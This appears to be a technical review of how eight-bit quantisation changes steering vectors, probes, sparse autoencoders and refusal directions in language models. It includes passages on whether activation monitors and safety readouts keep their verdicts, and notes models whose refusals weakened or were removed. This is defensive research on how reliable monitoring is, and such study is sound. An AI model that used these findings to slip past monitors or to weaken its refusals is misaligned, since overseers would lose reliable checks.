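The three studies of eight-bit steering described below all used LLM.int8(), which rounds most activations as well as the weights, although two of the studies describe it as weight-only. None measured how this rounding interacts with a steering vector, so what follows is inferred from the method's design.

Adding the steering vector introduces almost no error, because the residual stream stays in 16 bits. The model then normalises the steered activation by dividing it by its root mean square, and LLM.int8() rounds the result to eight bits for the next matrix product. LLM.int8() uses one scale per token, so if steering raises the token's largest value, it rounds all the other values more coarsely.

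Suppose that a token's largest normalised value is 4.0, and that steering raises the value in some other dimension:

| Value in the steered dimension | Precision used for that dimension | Step for the token's other values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 bits | 0.031 |
| 5.5 | 8 bits | 0.043 |
| 7.0 | 16 bits | 0.031 |

Once the value exceeds the threshold of 6.0, the software moves that dimension to the 16-bit part, and the grid becomes fine again. The step therefore never exceeds 6/127, or about 0.047, however strong the steering is. The software moves the dimension for the whole batch, so steering one prompt could slightly change the rounding of the others.

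Most steering vectors probably don't push any dimension that far. A vector of length 8, spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, adds only 0.125 to each, while a typical value in a residual stream of length 9.4 is about 0.147. Normalisation has a larger effect. If the vector is at right angles to the original activation, the combined length is 12.3, so normalising shrinks the original content to 76% of its usual size. The rounding grid stays about as coarse, so the relative error on that content grows by about 30%, for example from 0.9% to 1.2%. This increase is small compared with the effect of the steering itself.

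The limit on the step size depends on the outlier threshold. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that setting the threshold to 0.0 makes a model run significantly faster, but this also switches off the separate treatment of outliers. A steering vector concentrated in a few dimensions could then make the step size much larger. A true weight-only build doesn't round the activations, so quantisation can affect steering only through the rounded weights.

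### What steering costs at equal effect

Steering usually makes a model somewhat worse at other tasks. Bhandari and Wade tested whether this loss is larger in quantised models, using FP16, INT8 and NF4 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They repeated every experiment five times with fresh examples and test questions. They built each version's steering vector from its own activations on the same examples, so the results apply to people who build a vector on the model they run.

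For sentiment, they compared the versions as follows:

1. They steered each version at a range of strengths and had a classifier judge whether the text was negative, neutral or positive.
2. They chose a target effect, usually half of the largest effect in the FP16 model.
3. They found the strength at which each version reached that target.
4. They measured accuracy on 200 GSM8K maths problems without steering and at that strength. The drop in accuracy is the cost of steering.

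For example, if steering lowers accuracy from 90% to 87% in FP16 and from 89% to 87% in INT8, the drops are 3 points and 2 points, and the difference (INT8 minus FP16) is −1 point. A positive difference would mean that steering lowers accuracy more in the quantised model.

Gemma needed a much wider range of steering strengths, so the researchers left it out of the sentiment experiment. The table gives the results for the other three models in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

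| Model | INT8 cost minus FP16 cost | NF4 cost minus FP16 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to call two costs equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within ±3 points. The combined INT8 result meets this criterion, but the results for individual models are all inconclusive. They present the combined result as descriptive because their final plan includes four models and three judged behaviours, and this paper covers only three of those twelve combinations.

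The combined interval may also be too narrow. It matches a calculation that assumes a normal distribution and treats each model's uncertainty as exactly known. Using a t distribution to allow for having only three models, much as the paper does for the five runs within each model, would widen the interval to roughly −3.9 to +2.0 points. It would then extend beyond ±3, but only on the side where steering causes a smaller loss in INT8, so a large extra loss still looks unlikely.

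The upper end of the interval is more informative than the label "equivalent". Steering lowered the FP16 models' scores by 2 to 5 points, so a 3-point margin would allow that drop to more than double in some cases. The published interval suggests an extra drop of at most 0.7 points on average, and the wider interval suggests at most 2.0.

Mistral's unsteered NF4 model had already lost 18 points on GSM8K, so it had less accuracy left to lose to steering. Its result therefore doesn't mean that steering works better in four bits.

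The quantised models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the FP16 strength to reach the target, with some needing more and others less. In an earlier pilot at a different layer, they had needed 10% to 20% more strength, but the main experiment did not repeat this result. A user can start from the strength that works in 16 bits, but will probably need to adjust it.

### Why a multiple-choice test missed the damage

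Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure the harm from steering with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy stayed the same at every steering strength, which seemed to suggest that steering did no harm.

The explanation is how often the software adds the vector in each test. It added the vector only at the last token. To score a multiple-choice question, the software runs the model once and compares the probabilities of the answer letters, so it adds the vector only once and leaves the activations for the rest of the question unchanged. When the model writes out a solution, the software adds the vector again for every new token, often hundreds of times. In a control experiment that added the vector at every position of the question, MMLU accuracy dropped from 80% to 36%.

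A multiple-choice test can make steering appear harmless at any precision. To compare how steering affects an eight-bit model and its original, researchers need a task in which both models write text while being steered.

### Making answers longer or shorter

Bhandari and Wade also steered all four models towards longer or shorter reasoning, using vectors made from pairs of verbose and terse answers. They counted the tokens in replies that ended normally instead of using a classifier, and treated replies that reached 2,048 tokens or fell into repetition as failures.

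Steering towards longer replies worked gradually at first. Raising the steering strength from 0 to 40 increased Qwen2.5-7B's median reply length from 203 to 258 tokens. At higher strengths, replies ran on towards the length limit, and eventually none ended normally. Steering towards shorter replies worked much less well. Replies became at most 12% to 30% shorter before the models suddenly began returning empty replies.

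The usable range of steering strengths varies greatly between models, but much of the difference comes from the length of the residual stream. The third column of the table gives the end of the range divided by that length.

| Model | Strengths with few failures | Share of residual-stream length | Greatest shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | 15% | about 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | 64% to 85% | about 30% |
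| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | 38% | about 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | 50% | about 12% |

Quantisation didn't change this pattern. The FP16, INT8 and NF4 versions of each model had similar curves and collapsed at roughly the same strengths. With only about ten prompts at each strength, though, a small shift in the point of collapse could have gone unnoticed.

The method for comparing accuracy loss at equal steering effect failed here. It set the target as a share of the most extreme effect, which for three of the models was the reply length of zero after collapse. It therefore selected steering strengths close to those that caused collapse, where the measured accuracy loss reflected broken output more than steering. The researchers then excluded any strength at which more than 10% of replies failed. With this correction, steering towards longer replies lowered the FP16 models' GSM8K accuracy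 by between 0.6 and 2.3 points.

Llama was the exception in INT8. It lost 23.1 points when steered towards longer answers, compared with 2.1 points in FP16. This is the study's only sign of a serious problem with eight-bit steering, but the average is unreliable because the runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 32.7 points). If all five runs were included, the standard error would be about 15 points. One run that lost about 80 points and four that lost about 9 each would produce almost the same average and spread.

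The INT8 model may have been closer to collapse at the selected steering strength in some runs, but the paper doesn't establish this. Llama's results were also inconsistent in FP16, so rounding may not be the main cause. Anyone who steers the length of a model's answers should test several strengths on their own build and count failed replies, since averaging only the successful ones would hide the collapse.

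### Using a 16-bit vector in an eight-bit model

Bhandari and Wade always made a new vector for each quantised model and left to later work the question of whether one could be reused. Makarov (2026) examined this question in *One Vector or Many?*, using toxicity in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. He made the vectors from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic online comments. The models continued 3,000 toxic prompts for up to 50 tokens each, and a classifier scored the continuations.

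INT8 shifted the average activations by 2% to 3% of their length, and NF4 shifted them by 7% to 11%. Without steering, the INT8 models were not significantly more toxic or repetitive than the originals. NF4 made Granite's continuations 12% more toxic, a significant increase. The 8% increase for Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Makarov compared the ordinary steering vector with a method that sorts activations into 32 clusters and steers each token mainly according to the clusters nearest to it. At a steering strength of 3, the clustered method removed about 91% of the toxicity in both 16-bit models and 88% to 92% in the quantised ones. The table shows how much less toxicity it left than the ordinary vector did under the same conditions.

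| | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 39% less | 61% less |
| INT8, steering made on the 16-bit model | 29% less | 60% less |
| NF4, steering made on the 16-bit model | 46% less | 56% less |
| NF4, steering made on the NF4 model | 36% less | 57% less |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the ordinary vector worked in INT8. If the clustered method left 8% to 12% of the original toxicity, the ordinary vector removed about 83% to 89% in Gemma and 70% to 80% in Granite. In 16 bits, it removed 85% in Gemma and 76% in Granite. So a vector made on the 16-bit model appears to have worked about as well in INT8.

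Makarov directly compared reused 16-bit steering with newly made steering only in NF4. For the ordinary vector and two of the three clustered methods he tested, reuse never left significantly more toxicity than making the steering anew. By the 95% intervals, reuse could have added at most 14% of the toxicity that remains with the ordinary vector. The third clustered method did better when reused in four of six comparisons, but it was unstable, and refitting changed it a lot even at full precision.

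There is no such direct comparison for INT8, because Makarov only reused 16-bit steering vectors and Bhandari and Wade only made new ones. Both approaches worked, though, and reuse also worked in NF4, where the rounding error is much larger. If a good 16-bit vector exists, it is therefore probably unnecessary to make a new one for an eight-bit build.

The choice of examples may matter more than the precision. When Makarov refitted the clustered steering at full precision on random 80% subsets of the comments, its average push changed at least as much as it did under INT8. An entirely new set of comments would change it more. If the comments are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the average over $N$ comments and the average over 80% of them has variance $0.25\,\sigma^2/N$. The difference between averages over two separate sets of $N$ comments has variance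 $2\,\sigma^2/N$, which is eight times as large, so the typical distance is √8, or about 2.8, times as large.

Rounding is also a much smaller change than retraining. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* describes a direction that controls cognitive biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but didn't transfer cleanly to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with the same architecture. So a direction that works in a 16-bit model may fail in an eight-bit copy of a different fine-tuned version, even if the rounding is harmless.

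Makarov's data also show that a single token can distort a steering vector. In Granite, the first token's activation had a median length of 4,146 at the steered layer, compared with 14.4 for the other tokens. A 1% error in the first token's activation would be almost three times as long as a typical activation for the other tokens. Makarov therefore left the first token out when making the vectors, which is sensible at any precision.

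### The refusal direction

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) examines the direction in the residual stream closely tied to refusal. It compares Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models with copies compressed by LLM.int8(), four-bit AWQ or pruning, which sets many weights to zero.

Refusal still depended mainly on a single direction in every compressed model with reported results. In the eight-bit models, the most effective direction came from the same layer and token position as in the originals. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.996 for Llama-2 and 0.99 for Llama-3. The AWQ models were just as close, but the pruned models had similarities of only 0.34 to 0.90.

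Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantised models stay safer than pruned ones. But they measured harmful answers only in the original and pruned models, so their results don't show that the eight-bit models refused as often as before.

Their results for pruned models don't fit the explanation well either. One pruned Llama-2 had a similarity of only 0.35, but its rates of harmful answers stayed within 4 percentage points of the original's in all four tests. One pruned Llama-3 had a similarity of 0.90, and its rates rose by 3 to 12 points. Part of Llama-2's low similarity may come from comparing directions at different layers and token positions, since pruning changed which layer and position were most effective.

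### Do similar vectors steer alike?

All three studies use cosine similarity as evidence that quantisation preserves steering directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.99 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 can still differ noticeably. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The last column of the table gives this length as a percentage.

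| Format and behaviour | Cosine with the 16-bit vector | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| INT8, toxicity, 2B models | at least 0.9998 | at most 2% |
| INT8, sentiment and length, 7–9B models | 0.989 to 0.998 | 6% to 15% |
| INT8, refusal, 7–8B models | 0.99 and 0.996 | about 14% and 9% |
| NF4, toxicity, 2B models | 0.993 to 0.996 | 9% to 12% |
| NF4, sentiment and length, 7–9B models | 0.945 to 0.990 | 14% to 33% |

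The INT8 toxicity vectors may be closer to their originals because each one averages over thousands of whole comments, which removes more random error. The studies also used different models, so other explanations are possible.

How much a 15% error changes a steering vector's effect depends on the error's direction. Suppose that only one direction in the residual stream affects the behaviour, and that the original vector has a cosine of 0.1 with it. In the worst case, the whole error lies along that direction, and a new vector with a cosine of 0.989 to the original could have almost two and a half times the original effect, or a weaker effect in the opposite direction. If the error points in a random direction, typically only about 1/64 of it will lie along the direction that matters, and the effect will change by 2% or 3%.

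The random case is more realistic, but rounding errors are not entirely random, and Kaya's four-bit builds showed that the pattern of the errors can matter. High similarity also doesn't rule out changes in the layers above. Some of Kadadekar's four-bit models lost most of their refusals although their refusal directions had barely changed.

Nor does low similarity prove that two vectors behave differently. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output scores is approximately

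$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each score responds to each dimension of the activation. If $v_0$ is a vector for which $J v_0 = 0$, then adding it to $v$ leaves the output unchanged. In a model with two dimensions where only the first affects the output, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) steer identically, although their cosine is only 0.32.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed one vector from the difference between average activations and the other from the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but both produced text with similar trait scores. The average difference in scores never exceeded about a quarter of a standard deviation.

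These results support the idea less strongly than they seem to. The two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 point in largely opposite directions but gave similar sentiment scores. If one made the text more positive, the other might be expected to make it more negative. Perhaps neither had much effect, or the classifier was too crude to detect the effect.

The researchers also added random vectors at right angles to the original and found little change in the trait scores. But these additions changed the model's next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering did. The experiment shows that a model's output can change substantially with little change in its trait scores, but not that the vectors are interchangeable. The argument from $J$ is still valid wherever some directions have no effect on the model's output, though it doesn't establish how many such directions a real model has.

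A cosine close to 1 therefore helps rule out serious errors in making a vector, but only a behavioural test can show whether the vector steers the eight-bit model as intended.

Another quick check is to measure how closely the activation differences from individual example pairs match the direction of the final steering vector, in both the 16-bit and eight-bit models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when these directions are similar, so a clear drop in similarity in the eight-bit model would be a reason to test further. The distance between a vector's positive and negative examples is less useful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between that distance and how well the vector steered.

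### Models, formats and behaviours still to test

None of the three INT8 studies tested a model larger than 9 billion parameters. Bhandari and Wade considered adding a 70-billion-parameter model but chose Gemma-2-9B instead. The studies therefore leave out the larger models, which researchers with few graphics cards most need to run in eight bits. A general failure of steering in these models seems unlikely, because carefully quantised eight-bit models keep their capabilities at 70 and even 405 billion parameters. However, larger models can also be more sensitive to rounding in their activations.

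These studies didn't test steering in FP8 either. FP8 adds more rounding error to the weights than INT8 but less than four-bit formats, so toxicity steering, which worked in both INT8 and NF4, would probably work in FP8. FP8 might even handle very strong steering better than plain INT8, because outliers reduce its accuracy less. But an FP8 build usually rounds the activations as well as the weights, while NF4 leaves activations in 16 bits, so the comparison with NF4 isn't exact.

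The studies also cover few behaviours. They measured steering of sentiment, answer length and toxicity at eight bits, while the refusal study mainly compared directions. Bhandari and Wade dropped refusal from their plan and are still collecting data on truthfulness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also cite an earlier experiment in which Chang and Yasin (2025) steered an eight-bit Gemma-2-2B on factual questions, without a matching 16-bit test.

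The existing comparisons also average over many prompts. Steering could have the same average effect in both versions of a model but work on different prompts in each, just as an eight-bit model can keep its test score while changing many answers. None of the three studies reports how often this happens in INT8, so their averages are not enough for someone studying how a vector changes one particular reply.

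## Do probes and sparse autoencoders still read an eight-bit model?

Unlike steering, probes and sparse autoencoders read the residual stream without changing it. Researchers usually train them on a 16-bit model, and people running an eight-bit copy would like to reuse them without retraining. The evidence so far suggests that this mostly works. Autoencoders trained at 16 bits reconstruct eight-bit activations about as well as the original ones, and nearly all their features keep a similar firing pattern. The evidence on probes is also encouraging, but it consists mainly of average scores, which can hide changes in individual predictions.

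### How researchers make the two tools

A linear probe has one weight for each dimension of the residual stream at a chosen layer, plus a constant. To train it, a researcher collects labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and records the activation $x$ for each. The software then adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the score $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero for most true statements and below zero for most false ones.

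A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The recipe in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a small network with one hidden layer, which is typically wider than the residual stream. In a common form, the network turns an activation into a list of feature strengths $f$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

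Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so the network represents each activation as a sum of a few directions. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature fires (has a strength above zero) to try to work out what it stands for.

A probe or sparse autoencoder can be tested on a quantised model in two ways, and *ApexQuant* (2026) uses both for probes on image encoders. Training a new probe on the quantised model's activations shows whether they still contain the information, while applying the original probe unchanged shows whether the information is still encoded in the same way. Any rescaling of the original probe's inputs should also stay the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), for example, keeps the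 first model's means and standard deviations when it moves a probe to another model.

### When a small movement changes a probe's verdict

Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions and a probe had weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −1. The table shows what happens when quantisation moves an activation by a distance of 0.1.

| Original activation | Direction of movement | New activation | Score before | Score after |
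|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.55) | against the probe's weights | (0.94, 0.47) | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| (1.00, 0.55) | at right angles to them | (1.08, 0.49) | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| (2.00, 1.00) | against the probe's weights | (1.94, 0.92) | +1.00 | +0.90 |

Only the first classification changes. A probe's classification changes only if the activation moves along the probe's weights and the score was already close to zero. Movement at right angles to the weights doesn't affect the score, however large the movement is.

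In a real model with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a random shift in an activation is at right angles to the probe's weights. But rounding can also push every activation in the same direction, as it did to a small degree in Makarov's INT8 models. If part of that common shift lies along the probe's weights, all the scores rise or fall together.

The usual measure of a probe's quality, the AUC, can't detect such a shift. The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every score leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial data, where a shift that left the AUC exactly the same cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy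 lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal itself had weakened.

### Probes carried over to a quantised model

The largest test appears to be Duan's benchmark *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). According to Varshney, it covers 840 combinations with quantised models, and the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.006. Fine-tuning did much more damage. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to protect private data handled by AI agents, also reports that its probes were largely robust to the level of quantisation, but most lost accuracy when moved from Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned version.

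*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how far apart a model's activations are for contrasting sets of prompts. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to INT8 or INT4 changed this separation by at most 4.4%, with the largest change at INT4.

None of these results shows how many individual verdicts change at eight bits. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, counted the changes caused by a smaller disturbance. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise sentiment or spam in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed only the batch size or the floating-point format, without quantising anything. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 points.

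In BF16, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1% of their length in the two larger models. An eight-bit build probably moves them several times as far. If the share of probe classifications that flip grows in proportion, it would still be below 1%, but this is a rough extrapolation. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) tested models that turn inputs into vectors for search and classification, and found that 6% to 7% of classifications changed with weights and activations both in eight bits (W8A8). The models and task are different, but the result is a reason to count flips before relying on a probe in a W8A8 build.

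When a monitor reads the model's own replies, its verdict may also change simply because the text is different. Khatri found that 12.9% of verdicts changed when the generated text had diverged between two runs, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when it had stayed the same. Eight-bit models reword most of their replies, so a researcher should feed both builds the same text to test the probe itself.

### Autoencoders on Gemma 3

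A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, describes an experiment with autoencoders trained on the 16-bit versions of Google's Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The author applied them unchanged to builds made with LLM.int8() and NF4, reading one layer of each model on about 200,000 tokens of text. The main measure was unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses:

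$$\frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The table also gives the change in cross-entropy, which measures prediction error.

| Model | Precision | Change in cross-entropy | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BF16 | – | 0.0035 |
| | INT8 | +0.55% | 0.0038 |
| | NF4 | +1.99% | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B | BF16 | – | 0.0042 |
| | INT8 | −0.30% | 0.0041 |
| | NF4 | +2.69% | 0.0044 |

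The autoencoders missed less than half a percent of the variance at every precision. This could mean that they still work well on quantised activations, or that quantisation hardly moved the activations. To tell the two apart, the author divided the size of the movement by the size of the autoencoder's error on the 16-bit model. The ratios ranged from 1.10 to 1.87, so quantisation moved the activations by more than the autoencoder's error. The author concludes that the flat result is informative.

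The paper adds that good reconstruction doesn't show that the same features fire. An autoencoder has more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so it can often build the same activation from different sets of features. If three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 2) could come from the third alone or from the first two together.

The noise-floor ratios imply that the feature strengths changed. If they had stayed exactly the same, the reconstruction would have stayed in place while the activation moved. With a ratio of 1.1 and a movement unrelated to the original error, the squared error would then have grown by a factor of 1 + 1.1², or about 2.2, raising the 4B model's unexplained variance from 0.0035 to about 0.0077. The measured value was only 0.0038, so the reconstruction must have moved with the activation. Slightly different strengths for the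 same features could explain this, but so could different features.

A few huge values can also dominate the variance. In Makarov's tests of Granite, the first token's activation vector was almost 300 times as long as a typical one. In texts of 512 tokens, the first tokens alone would account for over 99% of the variance. An autoencoder that reconstructed them perfectly but explained none of the variance in the other tokens would have an unexplained variance of about 0.006, not much worse than the values in the table.

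Gemma 3 might have the same problem. Khatri found that the 4B model's activations overflow FP16 by the seventeenth of its 34 blocks, about the depth at which the experiment read them. The post doesn't say whether the measurement excluded first tokens or dimensions with unusually large values. Repeating it without them, or reporting the error for each dimension, would show how much the result depends on them.

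### Whether the same features fire

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on reconstruction, and also checked whether the features matched expected concepts and whether people could explain when they fired. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared the features directly for quantised models.

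He ran the 16-bit and quantised versions of a model on the same tokens, applied the same autoencoder to both, and correlated each feature's activation strengths across the two versions. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9. He counted only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the 16-bit model, which left 5,688 for Pythia-70M and 7,144 for Gemma-2-2B.

| Weights | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
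|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| INT7 | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| INT6 | 62.4% | 51.3% |
| INT4 | 14.5% | 12.4% |

At INT8, about 96 features in Pythia and 65 in Gemma fell below 0.9, and none fell below 0.5. This is the best evidence that a feature found in a 16-bit model still means much the same in an eight-bit copy. It also suggests that most of the changes in strength in the Gemma 3 experiment were small, though the models and quantisation methods differ.

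Eight-bit precision leaves little margin, since removing one more bit doubles the rounding error and degrades almost a fifth of Gemma's features. The average correlation for Gemma at INT8 was 0.966, so a stricter threshold than 0.9 might exclude many more features. Correlation also ignores scale. A feature that fired at half its former strength on every token would still have a correlation of 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could miss it.

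Weak features are the most at risk. At INT6, 5% of the Gemma features in the quarter with the lowest peak strengths survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Weak features are probably also the first to degrade at eight bits, so they are worth checking separately.

Duan simulated the rounding and applied it only to the weights, with one scale per output. An LLM.int8() or FP8 build also rounds activations and could do worse, while a build with a separate scale for each small group of weights could do better. His claim that perplexity misses damage to features rests partly on the INT7 version of Gemma, which had better perplexity than the unquantised model. However, the unquantised model's perplexity was 459 by one method and 46 by another, whereas Dettmers and colleagues measured about 14 on web text for a model of similar size. The texts and tokenisers differ, but such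 a large gap suggests that Gemma was not running under normal conditions.

### Neurons and attributions

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined single neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward block, using LLM.int8() for eight-bit quantisation and NF4 for four-bit. Their main method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributed to an answer. They called a neuron salient if its contribution was more than 80% of the largest in its layer, and counted the salient neurons in the first, middle and last layers.

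| Model | Salient neurons, 16-bit | Change at INT8 | Change at NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | +19% | +14% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 0% | +9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | +9% | +5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | −6% | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | −1% | −25% |

The counts changed more within individual layers than in total. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the count fell from 816 to 439 at INT8, but it rose in the other two layers. Equal counts also don't show that the same neurons matter, since two lists of 1,280 neurons could have none in common.

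The share of dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, barely changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.45% at eight. The number of neuron pairs with closely correlated activations changed more. At INT8, it fell by 17% in Phi-2 and rose by 11% in Llama-2-7B. In both models, this count changed more at eight bits than at four. Either the measure is noisy, or rounding the activations, which the four-bit format NF4 doesn't do, has a separate effect.

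The Phi-2 results need particular caution because the model's INT8 version also lost 17% accuracy on a sentiment test and 5% on a test of physical common sense. Singh and Sajjad allowed only one output token per answer, so a change in how the model began its reply could explain part of the loss. They conclude that quantisation caused no drastic change overall, but that its effects depend on the model and task.

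Two other studies suggest where changes might appear. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantisation caused modest losses in the recall of facts and traced them to the last layers, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compares maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction in original and quantised image classifiers. For one INT8 network, the most important fifth of the image had an overlap of 0.69 with the original's, where 1 would be identical. The explanation of a single prediction can therefore change more than the prediction itself.

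### Recognition of danger before the reply

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested whether quantised models still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones before they write anything. Their readout, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model ready to use later:

1. For each layer, the software calculates how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer, and averages the result over 100 ordinary texts. This gives a matrix $J$.
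2. It takes the activation at the last token of a prompt, multiplies it by $J$ and passes the result through the model's output head, which scores every word in the vocabulary.
3. It counts how many of the top 100 words are on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and adds up the counts over all layers.

The researchers compared 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The table gives the AUC of these counts. INT8 means LLM.int8() and INT4 means NF4.

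| Model | AUC in BF16 | Change at INT8 | Change at INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 |

INT8 barely changed the separation. The result for a second list, of words that signal compliance, changed by at most 0.005 at INT8 but by up to 0.048 at INT4. The share of harmful replies also changed little at INT8, by between −1.9 and +2.9 percentage points.

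This is good evidence that the information about danger survives, but it doesn't show that a readout calculated before quantisation would still find it. Each build had its own newly calculated $J$, so the readout could adapt to changes in the model. The AUC also wouldn't change if all the counts shifted together. In Qwen3-1.7B at INT8, the average count for harmful prompts fell by 4%, from 219.6 to 211.2, while the AUC stayed the same.

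The method depends on the word list, so it misses danger that a model would describe in other words. A model can also recognise danger without refusing. The model with extra safety training separated the prompts as well as any other, yet a grader judged 34.5% of its replies harmful in BF16. Some of those were probably safe alternatives that the grader misread. Kaya's measurements along the refusal direction and Kadadekar's internal warning signs were also poor guides to behaviour.

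### Activation patching

All these methods find correlations. A feature they find can fire on dangerous prompts without affecting the reply. Activation patching tests for an effect by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. A researcher might copy an activation from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one and see whether the model now refuses.

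Repeating a 16-bit model's patching experiment on the eight-bit version would show whether the same layers still control the behaviour. When the two models answer a prompt differently, researchers could also copy activations from the eight-bit model into the 16-bit model to find where the difference arises. If copying the activation after layer 20 changes the answer but copying the one after layer 10 does not, the error that changed the answer arose between those layers.

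Duan, Singh and Sajjad, and the Gemma 3 post did not use patching. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that causal claims need an intervention of this kind. They mention that restoring the 16-bit weights in a few layers of an INT4 model noticeably changed its behaviour, although they had not chosen those layers for their ability to separate the prompts. The layers where a probe works best may therefore not be the ones that control the reply.

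### When a result comes only from a quantised model

Researchers whose hardware has little memory sometimes do all their work on an eight-bit version of a model. Their results are valid for that version but may not hold for the 16-bit original.

It is reasonable to assume that a strong, general result found in an eight-bit model also holds in the 16-bit original. If a probe separates two large sets of prompts by a wide margin, or a strong feature fires consistently on one topic, the evidence on eight-bit models gives little reason to expect a different result in 16 bits. The assumption is much less safe for results that depend on a single prompt, a weak or rarely active feature, a list of the most important neurons, or an exact threshold. Negative results also need care, because a weak signal missing from the eight-bit model might be present in the original.

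If only the larger models in a comparison are quantised, also running a smaller one in eight bits would help separate the effect of size from the effect of precision.

Checking directly whether eight-bit quantisation changes a probe's verdicts often takes less memory than it seems. Reading activations from the middle of a model requires only the layers up to that point, so the first half of Llama-3.1-70B needs about 70 GB in 16 bits and fits on one 80 GB card. The researcher can run a few hundred of the original prompts through those layers, apply the probe unchanged, and compare its verdicts with those from the eight-bit model. If none of 300 verdicts differ, the true rate of changed verdicts is probably below 1%.

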